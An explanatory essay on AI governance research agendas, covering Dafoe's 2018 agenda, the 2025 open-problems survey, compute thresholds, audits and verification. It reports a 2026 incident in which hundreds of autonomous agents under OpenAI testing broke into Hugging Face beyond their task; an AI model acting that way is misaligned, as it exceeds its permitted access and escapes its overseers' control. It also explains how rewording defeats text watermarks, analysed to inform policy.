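# Research agendas and open-problem lists for AI governance

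## What AI governance research is, and what an agenda or problem list does

AI governance is the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. These include laws, regulators, technical standards, company safety policies and agreements between states. This definition follows *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey written mainly for engineers and computer scientists. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defines the field more narrowly as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. A city's rule on facial recognition cameras falls under the first definition, but it falls under Dafoe's only so far as it affects that transition.

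Two related fields are technical AI governance, which develops technical analysis and tools to support the governance of AI, and technical alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A 2026 incident raises a question for each field. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese outlet ECO, reports that while OpenAI was testing two of its models, more than 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

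- An alignment researcher would ask how to train an agent so that it stays within its task even when breaking out would help it succeed.
- Someone in technical AI governance would ask how an outside body could establish how many break-outs have happened without relying on the company's own count.
- A lawyer or political scientist working on AI governance would ask which incidents a company must report, to whom, and what an authority may do when the reports are incomplete.

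Officials already face the last two questions. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Commission received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Dafoe distinguishes safety researchers, who study how to build AI, from governance researchers, who study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. The two fields overlap in places, especially where governance work is technical.

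### What the rules of 2026 rest on

Governments have begun to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Several of these rules depend on measurements that nobody yet knows how to make well. This is the main reason lists of research questions matter more now than in 2018.

Compute is the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI systems. Lawmakers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers typically use for decimals. Lawmakers count the total number of operations, but engineers also write FLOPS to mean operations per second, which is a speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

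In the EU that amount is 10^25 FLOP, which would take a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second more than three hundred years. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with "systemic risk" and brings extra duties. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations, and New York also requires that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

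Counting compute is attractive because a developer can do it early. Training takes a great deal of planning, so a company should know before the model is finished that it will cross the threshold, as Pinsent Masons points out from the Act's recitals. But compute is only a proxy for what legislators care about, which is what the model can do, and the relation between the two shifts. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, naming better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons, but it contains no method for choosing new ones.

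An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes in use. One evaluation might test a model's capability to find a flaw in software, and another its tendency to attack systems outside its task without being asked. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice instead. That arrangement still applied in December 2026, judging by the compliance advice in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers.

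Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed EU, US and Chinese policy documents to see how far the science lagged behind this wording. They reported that no evaluation existed for a wide range of risk scenarios. Where tests did exist, it was often uncertain whether they measured what they were supposed to. This evidence is more than two years old and testing has moved on since, so we can't use it to judge how large the gap is today. But missing standards have had legal consequences more recently. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law attributes the delay to the late arrival of both harmonised standards and national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

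Audits raise a further difficulty because somebody has to supply the standard that the auditor, usually an outsider, checks the company against. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the auditors will check whether companies comply with safety frameworks the companies wrote themselves. A developer with a framework that requires little could presumably pass. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit clause, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

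At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He is right that these definitions are missing, though he speaks for an industry that such rules would bind, and calling for definitions first is a familiar way to slow a law down. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the same panel who wants to require safety protocols and incident reports, raised the related problem that companies may end up choosing and paying their own auditors.

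One option is to rely less on measurement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If a company only has to publish its safety plans, the state need not decide which tests are good, but someone still has to verify that the company followed the plans.

Verification means checking that a claim about AI development or use is true without having to trust the party that makes it. It differs from evaluation. If a developer evaluates its model and reports a low score on a test of dangerous skills, an outsider who wants to verify the report has to establish that the developer ran the test as described, and on the model that customers get. In November 2026 three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, told EU leaders that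 the most demanding duties in the AI Act rely on what providers declare about themselves. In their letter, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. The signatories want tougher enforcement and so have reason to stress the gap, but Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon support their point.

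The Commission's powers over model providers have been in force since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far it has mostly asked questions. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for the Act, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, and put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents in early November. Virkkunen told journalists that requests always come first and investigations could follow.

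The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at the firm Baker McKenzie. Several bills in Congress would make audits or pre-deployment evaluations compulsory nationwide. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that one revision of the FRONTIER Act would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor would then need a way to tell how much of that work the AI systems had done. None of the Washington panellists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

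Demand for tests is growing among other governments too. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Four kinds of document

Since 2018, researchers, institutes and funders have published documents on which questions about governing AI need answers. People tend to call them all "research agendas", but they commit their writers to quite different things, so a fair criticism of one kind may not apply to another.

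A field-framing agenda is an argument that a problem exists, that it divides into certain parts, and that the questions under each part could turn out to matter. Dafoe, for example, says in his preface that he focuses on extreme risks, and he presents the governance problem as one of preparing for high-stakes developments that could come quickly. He offers no ranking and warns readers not to expect strong advice on what to prioritise, since he thinks a vast range of work needs doing and that researchers should specialise according to their own advantages and interests. People who disagree with such an agenda mostly disagree with its framing, so better questions about extreme risks will not persuade someone who thinks ordinary harms deserve attention first.

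An open-problem list is a catalogue of unsolved problems, often with example questions and without a ranking. It implies much less than an agenda does, only that each problem is open and that a solution would help somebody who governs AI. Reuel and colleagues, in the 2025 survey, are unusually explicit about these limits. They call their work an "incomplete catalog", take no position on whether the governance proposals behind the problems are desirable, and don't claim that solutions are feasible. They also warn that some solutions would conflict, since giving outsiders broad access to an AI system may make it harder to keep secure. The paper has 33 authors, and a note on its first page says that only the two lead authors necessarily endorse all of it. This is sensible for a broad catalogue, but it means that the long list of distinguished names is weak evidence that any single entry is important.

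Published documents mix features of agendas and problem lists. Reuel and colleagues also aim to introduce a field, and they sort its problems into a taxonomy, which is a way of framing them. Dafoe concedes that his agenda can feel like a "firehose" of questions.

A request for proposals is a funder's public call for projects on topics it names. The funder commits to considering applications and to paying for some if good ones arrive. It doesn't have to show that its topics are more important than others. But because its budget is finite, its choice of topics works as a ranking even if the funder doesn't call it one, and applicants will treat it that way. They learn from the call what somebody will pay for, which is useful to know but isn't the same as what most needs doing.

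A roadmap with dates puts steps in order and says when each should be complete. It is the easiest of these documents to prove wrong, because a date can pass with the step unfinished. For the Illinois audits, a problem list might include the entry "what should an audit of a frontier developer measure?" and remain correct for decades. Someone writing a roadmap would have to work back from 2028 and say by which month auditors need an agreed standard, who will write it, and what will be cut or changed if the research is late. Those details also make a roadmap easier for an official to use.

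### Who reads them

The first readers are researchers choosing a project. Dafoe wrote to introduce them to the field and orient them, and he cautions that getting up to speed can take several months because the field is so new. Reuel and colleagues try to shorten the search with a guide that sorts their problems by the reader's training, so a cryptographer or a hardware engineer can go straight to the relevant pages. The next readers are funders, whom Reuel and colleagues name on the first page. Dafoe addresses philanthropists who prioritise extreme stakes, alongside scholars and policymakers.

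Think tanks can use the same documents to decide what to study before a law comes up for debate. Government bodies have a more practical interest. Several states now run AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced AI systems and do related research, and regulators such as the EU's AI Office need working methods to carry out their duties. Officials rarely have time for a long survey, which is presumably why the 2025 one comes with a two-page policy brief. Some readers also help write these documents. Nicolas Moës, one of the 33 authors, is now vice-chair of the scientific panel under the AI Act, according to Uuk, and an alert from that panel can lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk.

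### The documents by date

- **July 2017 (first draft) and August 2018 (version 1.0):** Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*.
- **2024:** the position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*.
- **2024 (first version) and April 2025 (journal version):** *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues.
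- **2018 to 2026:** narrower lists on frontier risk management, AI agents, compute, the verification of international agreements and the science of evaluation; agendas for an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research; and funders' requests for proposals.

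## Dafoe's 2018 agenda: setting up the field

Allan Dafoe was a political scientist who studied war and peace between great powers. AI had interested him since he was a student, but he used to tell friends there was still time because machines couldn't beat humans at the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo did so in 2016. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that he had meant to start working on AI once he had tenure. Instead he contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute that studied the largest risks to humanity. By the time of the interview, nearly a dozen people there were working on governance. They called themselves the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is now the independent organisation GovAI.

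The agenda came out of this group. Dafoe wrote most of the text and thanks nearly forty people for their input, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He warns that some topics lie outside his expertise, so a short treatment doesn't mean a topic is minor, and he asks specialists to review what he has neglected. He expects AI to bring enormous benefits, but he says he focuses on dangers because risks often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to address them, and many people feel a loss more keenly than a gain. This focus doesn't imply that he thinks extreme outcomes are likely.

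### The lab that expects a breakthrough

Dafoe motivates the work with the hypothetical situation he most wants governance research to prepare for. A year from now, a leading AI lab concludes that with a big push it could probably reach superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. The domains might include cyber-operations, persuasion, lie detection, satellite image analysis, engineering and perhaps AI research itself. The lab's leaders are fairly sure that new capabilities are coming, but they don't know which will arrive first, what several modest ones could do in combination, how to make the system safe, or which deployment plan would turn out well for the world.

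An earlier, blunter version of the idea appears in Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution*, an undated set of slides. His sample projects there include a "deployment problem": what if the breakthrough came tomorrow? Either version explains a good deal about the agenda, because two years is very little time to found an international body or train experts, so whatever governments and labs would need at that moment has to exist beforehand.

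He then describes four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to leaders. Soldiers who refuse to fire on citizens have brought down governments in the past, and a dictator with autonomous weapons wouldn't need their consent.
- War between great powers, possibly nuclear. AI could make striking first more attractive, or shift power so fast that a state prefers to fight now. It could also speed up a crisis until humans can no longer manage it.
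- Superhuman systems that don't fully share human values, which could lead to extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks this is likelier if labs and countries are racing, because safety work plausibly takes time and money.
- Value erosion from competition. Even without a disaster, each actor may face the same steep choice again and again, between what it cares about and what keeps it competitive. Privacy and relative equality are examples he gave later of values that global competition may already be wearing down.

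The fourth risk is the least familiar and, in a way, the most general. It includes a race that sacrifices safety, since safety is then the value that competitors give up. In his opening chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, Dafoe kept all four risks but widened the first to cover inequality and social turbulence as well as authoritarian rule.

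Dafoe treats the four risks as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He therefore concludes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. He gives little argument for this strong claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his view that making advanced AI safe might be close to impossible. If it is, good institutions could help mainly by stopping people from building advanced AI.

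### Three clusters and a city

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters and compares them to the work of building a new city. In the abstract for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a January 2018 talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he called the third cluster "AI governance". By August he had renamed it "AI ideal governance", which left "AI governance" free to refer to the whole field.

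| Cluster | In the city | Some of Dafoe's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | How strong steel is and what it costs | Will many transformative capabilities arrive together or one at a time? How much safety work has to wait until late in development? Could outsiders see whether a system is safe? |
| AI politics | What developers, residents and businesses want, and how they might harm one another | Will AI make totalitarian governments more capable and resilient? When would a state take control of AI research or close it off? What could be an "AI Sputnik" moment? |
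| AI ideal governance | The master plan that people might agree to build | What values would humanity want its institutions to pursue? What is the least intrusive way to keep dangerous development in check? How can powerful actors be assured that a new regime is in their interest? |

The technical cluster comes first because its answers change the other questions. For example, if all the important capabilities arrive at once, studying the order in which they appear would be a waste of time. Dafoe uses a simple formula to show how a jump could happen. Suppose progress depends on three inputs and is limited by the scarcest one, so that f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z). If X is 0 and the other two are 1, progress is 0, and raising X, the bottleneck, to 1 immediately raises progress to 1. The unused stock of Y and Z is an "overhang", such as plentiful fast computers when only the right algorithm is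 missing.

A jump could also come from the gap between the computing power needed to train a system and the computing power needed to run it. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that training took between one million and 100 million times as much. A lab that had just trained the first general-purpose system could therefore use the same machines to run perhaps 10 million copies. His figures date from the time of game-playing programs, so the ratio is best read as an illustration.

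Dafoe uses the term "safety production function" for how much safety a developer gets from a given amount of money, talent, computing power and time. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe adds 1–10% to the cost of developing a system. On the medium view it adds 10–100%. On the hard view it adds more than 100%, and the task is like building a moon rocket without a test launch. Dafoe includes "we don't know" as a fourth position. Ordinary institutions can probably cope if safety is cheap and a small lead in performance brings little reward, but probably can't if safety is expensive and a small lead is very valuable.

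Dafoe uses Sputnik to illustrate the kind of research he wants in the politics cluster. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the launch in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not a significant development. The administration failed, and within months the government had reoriented its technology policy and set up the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe concludes that public opinion can move policy against the wishes of the elite, and he suggests using scenario-based surveys to anticipate such swings.

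Ideal governance gets four pages, compared with nineteen for the technical landscape and fourteen for politics. Dafoe admits it is the least developed cluster, both in the document and among researchers. He does identify its central conflict, between the autonomy of people and states and the need for security, which may call for surveillance or central control of AI projects.

### Choosing from an unranked list

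Dafoe gives criteria for choosing a question rather than a ranked list. A question is more likely to be important if it bears on a "crucial consideration", roughly one that could overturn a whole strategy, or if it directly informs an urgent policy decision. It is more tractable if a researcher can describe a well-defined way to attack it, work on it in isolation or reduce it to a matter of fact. Questions tend to be neglected when the answer wouldn't directly add to anyone's profit or power, and when they fall outside established disciplines. Dafoe then advises researchers to favour questions that suit their skills and interests, and his simplest rule is to start with the ones that "most grab you".

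These tests often conflict. Whether the great powers would ever accept a global inspection agency is an important and neglected question, but nobody can settle it in isolation or reduce it to a factual question. A survey of public attitudes to AI is easy to define but might change nothing. Dafoe doesn't say how much tractability to give up for importance, and newcomers are poorly placed to judge.

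Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris more about why he refused to rank the problems. He said that some matter more than others, but that the field was too uncertain about which core problems were precise and self-contained enough for many people to concentrate on. He thought it was better to match people to problems: historians to the failed plans for international control of nuclear weapons, economists to models of races, and philosophers to ethics. He agreed that the highest priority was "disentangling", a colleague's word for working out what the problems are. But few people can do that at once, and he thought there were already enough well-defined projects for everyone else.

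The agenda is also less neutral than its preface suggests. Dafoe introduces international security as "potentially most importantly". He says that questions about domestic politics matter less if general AI is within ten years, and that economic rivalry matters most while AI has no decisive military use. In effect, he ranks the topics by scenario, which helps readers who expect fast progress decide where to start but gives much less help to those who are unsure about timelines, as Dafoe was.

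There is some evidence that people used the agenda. Dafoe and Baobao Zhang (2019) surveyed how far the public trusted different actors to develop AI and whether people supported developing it at all. They reported that concern was greater among women, poorer and less educated people, and those without computer science experience. Their survey was a direct answer to one of the agenda's questions, but Dafoe had posed that question himself. Somebody also used the agenda for teaching, since a podcast directory lists its “International Security” and “AI Ideal Governance” sections as material for week 4. Neither example shows that the agenda led outsiders to choose different projects.

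There is also evidence on the other side. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe wrote that prioritisation had become "harder and more important", because a field that gives some weight to many kinds of risk has more questions to choose between. According to *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review, the field still lacked clarity, internally and externally, about its different research programmes, so the three clusters set up in the 2018 agenda had evidently not provided it.

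Dafoe's best defence is his estimate, in the same essay, that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research comes from building expertise, networks, credibility and a pool of trained people who can advise when a decision comes up, rather than from written answers. His own career fits this view, since he went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours. If he is right, the order of the questions matters less than getting capable people to start on any of them. But the 80% is his guess, and an institute director has an incentive to believe it. It also gives little help to a funder who has two good applications and money for one. An unranked list can attract people and give them a common vocabulary, and this one probably did, but someone else still has to set the priorities.

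### Races, and who would check

Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others. In such a race, two labs may both skip an extra year of testing that each would have done if it were alone. Dafoe suggests that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He finds this proposition plausible and important, but asks whether it is robust. In a footnote, he points to an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

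A lot of policy depends on the answer. If close races are worse, leading labs should arguably stop their methods from spreading, as Dafoe says elsewhere in the agenda, and secrecy becomes a safety measure. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to check what the leader is doing, and cooperation depends on their being able to check.

Dafoe conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate on AI under six conditions:

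1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance would consist of.
4. Anyone can verify compliance easily and quickly.
5. Being cheated would not be disastrous.
6. The other incentives to cheat are low.

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other domains on the last four. It might do better on the first if governments came to see racing as a threat to human survival, and on the second because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

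Dafoe then sets out four models of an outside institution, each stronger than the one before. The first, an international safety agency, would only write standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. He considers this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second, a body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also verify compliance, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. The third could enforce the rules itself. The last would control the technology directly, as American planners proposed for nuclear materials in 1946.

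Every model from the second onwards depends on verification, but the agenda gives little detail about how it would work. Dafoe hopes for "creative technical possibilities" and mentions cryptography that could reveal violations without exposing private data. He also asks whether inspectors could examine a machine's objectives separately from its capabilities, which might reveal fewer secrets. He doesn't say what an inspector would count, who would declare it, or how large a violation would have to be before anyone noticed. He discusses compute as an input to AI progress and as an asset that a state might restrict, but doesn't connect it to inspection. The earlier slides cover verification in a single line, "AI verification and agreements".

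Part of the reason is that AI has no obvious equivalent of enriched uranium. The nuclear planners of 1946 could identify steps in the fuel cycle that a country had little reason to take unless it wanted a bomb, and that an agency could monitor. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that a capable AI system built for one purpose can often do a dangerous task just as easily.

In 2020 Dafoe went further and argued that any blueprint for international control written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. This is a good argument against drafting a treaty early, but a weaker one against starting early on inspection tools, since a method for checking what a computer has done takes years to develop and doesn't depend on who negotiates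 the treaty.

In his later handbook chapter, Dafoe develops the theory further by modeling a race as an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk and even the losers bear the risk they bid. Under standard assumptions, two rational players each give up on average a third of what the prize is worth to them. In the simplest case, each player's valuation v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best bid is then v²/2, which averages 1/6, a third of the average valuation of 1/2. So if winning seems worth as much to a leader as avoiding nuclear war, Dafoe reasons, that leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of one. This average understates the risk some leaders would accept, because a player with the highest possible valuation bids half of it.

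He expects real leaders to do worse than the model. They may be overconfident, treat backing down as a humiliation, or be unable to see how much risk the other side is taking. The last problem leads him back to verification, where the chapter names an obstacle that the agenda had only implied. Inspectors need to see enough to reassure a rival, but what they see may also help that rival attack. He now mentions computer hardware as one of the few tangible things to inspect, at least for cyber-operations, but adds that its many civilian uses make it hard to inspect. Later work on verification starts largely from chips.

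### The agenda seen from 2026

Some of Dafoe's research questions have become practical problems for regulators. He asked whether anyone could measure the main inputs to AI, including compute, mostly because forecasters needed the numbers. Lawmakers now need them too, for the compute thresholds that the AI Act Service Desk and Skadden describe. Rapid growth in compute can make such thresholds awkward to use. Dafoe's agenda already cited an estimate by Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the compute behind leading systems was doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, compute would grow tenfold in less than a year, which is as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

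The letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises shows that Dafoe's question about what outsiders can observe has become just as urgent. Dafoe also listed AI that improves AI research as one route to sudden progress. The audits in the revised FRONTIER Act would cover this kind of AI, according to a report that Lau and colleagues relay.

Dafoe separated accidents in which a system is "too dumb" from those in which it is "too clever" and finds a solution that its designers didn't intend. The break-in at Hugging Face that ECO reported fits the second category. Dafoe's own examples were small, such as a program that learned to score points in a boat race by driving in circles. He also thought researchers were neglecting risks that emerge from many interacting agents.

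Other parts of the agenda are out of date. Dafoe's remark about cooperative relations with China conflicts with his handbook chapter, which describes the United States and China separating their supply chains and research, and the United States blocking sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. He also wrote in 2018 that AI systems remained narrow and failed at simple common-sense questions, but the EU now has a legal category for general-purpose models, and regulators are asking companies about agents that pursue long tasks by themselves.

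Dafoe hardly foresaw the role of ordinary domestic law. He covers public opinion and regulation together in less than a page, and his main worry there is that a public reaction could produce "overly reactive" rules. He mentions self-governance by AI companies only in a footnote. The standards he imagines come from an international agency, and he doesn't ask how to audit a company, what to do when no accepted test exists, or who should pay the auditor. Illinois will need answers before 2028, when Tam says its audits begin.

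## Open Problems in Technical AI Governance: the survey of 2024 and 2025

Dafoe asked in 2018 whether outsiders could see if an AI system was safe, but he left the methods to people with other training. By 2024 some of those people thought governments had begun to write rules before the methods were ready. Reuel, Soder and colleagues argued this in a position paper that called for more technical research and more technical talent in governance. The survey that followed in July 2024, by a larger group led by Anka Reuel at Stanford and Ben Bucknall at Oxford, addresses the need for research. It sorts the field's unsolved problems into a grid and includes 101 numbered example questions.

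### What technical work can do for policy

Reuel and colleagues list three uses of technical work: identify, inform and enhance. Researchers can identify where somebody needs to intervene, for example by tracking how quickly a risky capability is improving. They can inform a choice between policies when the better option depends on technical details. And they can enhance the options by building tools that make a policy enforceable or easier to comply with.

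Watermarking is an example of policymakers choosing an option before they had the information to judge it. A watermark here is a machine-readable pattern in an AI system's output that lets a detector recognise the output later. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, recalls that the idea was "a massive thing in policymaking circles" a couple of years earlier, although nobody was sure that a watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. Watermarks in text are especially hard to preserve because anyone can reword the text.

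Rewording a watermarked text can make the watermark hard to detect. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before the model picks each new word, then nudges the model towards green words. Someone who holds the key can count the green words. A person writing 200 words without the key would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A watermarked text with 150 green words is seven standard deviations above chance, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. But if somebody rewords the text until only 110 green words remain, the excess falls to 1.4 standard deviations, a score that about one ordinary text in twelve would reach by chance.

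Bucknall's more basic complaint is that policymakers hadn't settled what watermarks were for. The design above might work well against bulk spam, since people who produce thousands of pages a day may not bother to reword them. It would do little against a propagandist who rewords the text or uses a model without a watermark. Even with better engineering, legislators would still have to decide which of these problems the law should address.

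### Six capacities and four targets

The survey's grid has two dimensions, capacities and targets. A capacity is something people need to be able to do in order to govern AI, and a target is the part of AI development or use that the capacity applies to.

The six capacities are:

- **Assessment:** evaluating AI systems, including their wider effects on society.
- **Access:** interacting with systems, including their internal workings, and obtaining relevant data without unacceptable costs to privacy.
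- **Verification:** checking claims about how a developer built a system, what it can do and how safe it is.
- **Security:** protecting the components of a system from unauthorised access, use or tampering.
- **Operationalization:** translating principles, legal requirements and policy goals into technical procedures or standards.
- **Ecosystem monitoring:** studying how AI development, its applications and their effects change over time.

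The four targets follow the order a developer would meet them. Data covers the datasets used to train and test systems. Compute covers the hardware and processing. Models and algorithms include the training software and a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Deployment covers the use of systems in the real world and everything that results from it.

The table gives one example from each cell, along with the number of example questions for each capacity.

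| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful items in training data | Classify what a data centre is running | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on society | 29 |
| Access | Let outsiders study private datasets | Reduce inequality in access to compute | Let third parties examine models | Share records of use | 15 |
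| Verification | Check which data trained a model | Check where chips are | Check a model's claimed properties | Recognise AI-generated content | 24 |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make hardware resist tampering | Prevent theft of models | Detect attacks on a system in use | 23 |
| Operationalization | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* | 3 |
| Ecosystem monitoring | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* | *All targets* | 7 |

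The first four capacities apply to each of the four targets separately, which produces sixteen cells. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring each cover all four targets in a single section, which partly explains why they have so few questions. Even so, operationalization has only three, while the sixteen cells average nearly six each, and officials use it whenever they turn a statute into a requirement that an engineer can follow.

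Bucknall describes how this translation works for compute thresholds. Technical experts propose several ways to count a developer's compute, and policymakers check which models each method would cover. If policymakers want to cover only a handful of models, they tell the experts, who revise the proposal. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a final training run and another 3 × 10^24 to generate artificial training data. The developer falls below the EU threshold of 10^25 if only the final run counts, and above it if both count. Engineers can calculate both totals, but deciding which one the law should use is a policy choice.

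Bucknall says the exchange is hard to organise because people tend to assume that expertise passes only from engineers to officials. A list of technical questions doesn't help much with this. The list has few questions under operationalization, perhaps because an engineer can do little of that work alone.

The paper includes an appendix on its method and the method's limits, and Reuel and colleagues put the questions and related resources in an online repository. The grid is a product of expert judgement. Specialists are well placed to know where current methods fail, but they may give more room to the problems they already study. Bucknall says the writers thought the set was "fairly comprehensive", a stronger claim than the paper's own "incomplete catalog". There is no independent list to check the set against, so the number of questions under a heading shouldn't be read as a measure of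 importance.

### Cleaning a dataset without giving directions to the harm

The cell for assessment of data begins with the problem of finding harmful items in a training set, which is difficult because of the scale. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, contains more than five billion pairs of images and captions, too many for anyone to check by hand.

Curators therefore need automatic filters, but when harmful items are rare, even a good filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 5,000 of five billion entries are harmful, and that a filter catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about five million harmless entries, so only one flagged entry in a thousand would be harmful. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 14,000 hours. Curators could delete everything the filter flags, but that can remove harmless material about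 particular groups or subjects and so change how a model treats them.

Researchers have found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Such material is even harder to review because in many countries it is illegal for ordinary researchers to view or store it. One alternative is to compare the images' digital fingerprints with lists kept by child-protection organisations, but this finds only copies of known images.

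Reuel and colleagues raise a further problem with LAION-5B: how can a curator remove harmful items without pointing people to them? The dataset is a list of links and captions, and many people already have copies. If the curator publishes a cleaned list, anyone with an old copy can subtract one from the other:

removed items = old list − cleaned list

If the curator removed only abuse material, the difference between the original and cleaned versions is a directory of that material. The more precise the cleaning, the more useful the directory is to someone looking for abuse material.

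The curator could reduce this risk in several ways, each with drawbacks. Withdrawing the whole dataset would leave existing copies in circulation, and outside researchers could no longer study the official version. The curator could first ask the websites that host the images to delete them, so that the dataset's links no longer work. This is probably the best option where it works, but it depends on many hosts cooperating, and somebody may have saved the images elsewhere.

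A third option is to hide the harmful links among harmless ones. In the example above, the curator could remove 50 million entries, of which 5,000 are harmful. One removed entry in 10,000 would then lead to abuse material, compared with one in a million in the original dataset, so a person with a filter would still have a hundred times less to search. The curator would also lose 1% of the data. More decoys would give better protection but a worse dataset, so somebody has to decide how many to use.

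The same cell covers tools for exploring large datasets. An official checking whether a dataset contains medical records needs search tools and metadata, which records each item's source and licence. Without these, every investigation has to start with the raw files.

A third group of problems concerns attribution, or tracing a model's behaviour back to the data that caused it. Attribution matters when a model reproduces a copyrighted picture or gives dangerous advice and somebody wants to know which items to remove from the training data. The direct way to test one item is to train the model with and without it and compare the results, but doing this for each of five billion items would take five billion extra training runs.

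Influence functions are a cheaper mathematical approximation. Let L be the model's loss, a measure of its error. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on training item z, which shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the error on that item, and let g_t be the same for the output under investigation. If there are n training items, removing z changes the loss on the output by roughly

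(1/n) · g_t^T · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here H is a table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradients change as the weights change. The formula needs no retraining, but H has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 10 billion weights, that is 10^20 entries, far too many to store, so researchers approximate H as well. The formula also assumes that training has reached a stable minimum, which is rarely true of large models. The only sure way to check the estimate is to retrain the model, which the method was meant to avoid. A court might accept such an estimate as a reason to investigate further, but it would be weak evidence that one photograph caused one output.

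Removing harmful data from a dataset doesn't change models that developers have already trained on it. Developers would need to remove the data's effect from those models, which researchers call machine unlearning. The survey lists this problem under security of models, so someone dealing with a single case of harmful data would have to work in at least two cells of the grid.

### Letting an auditor in

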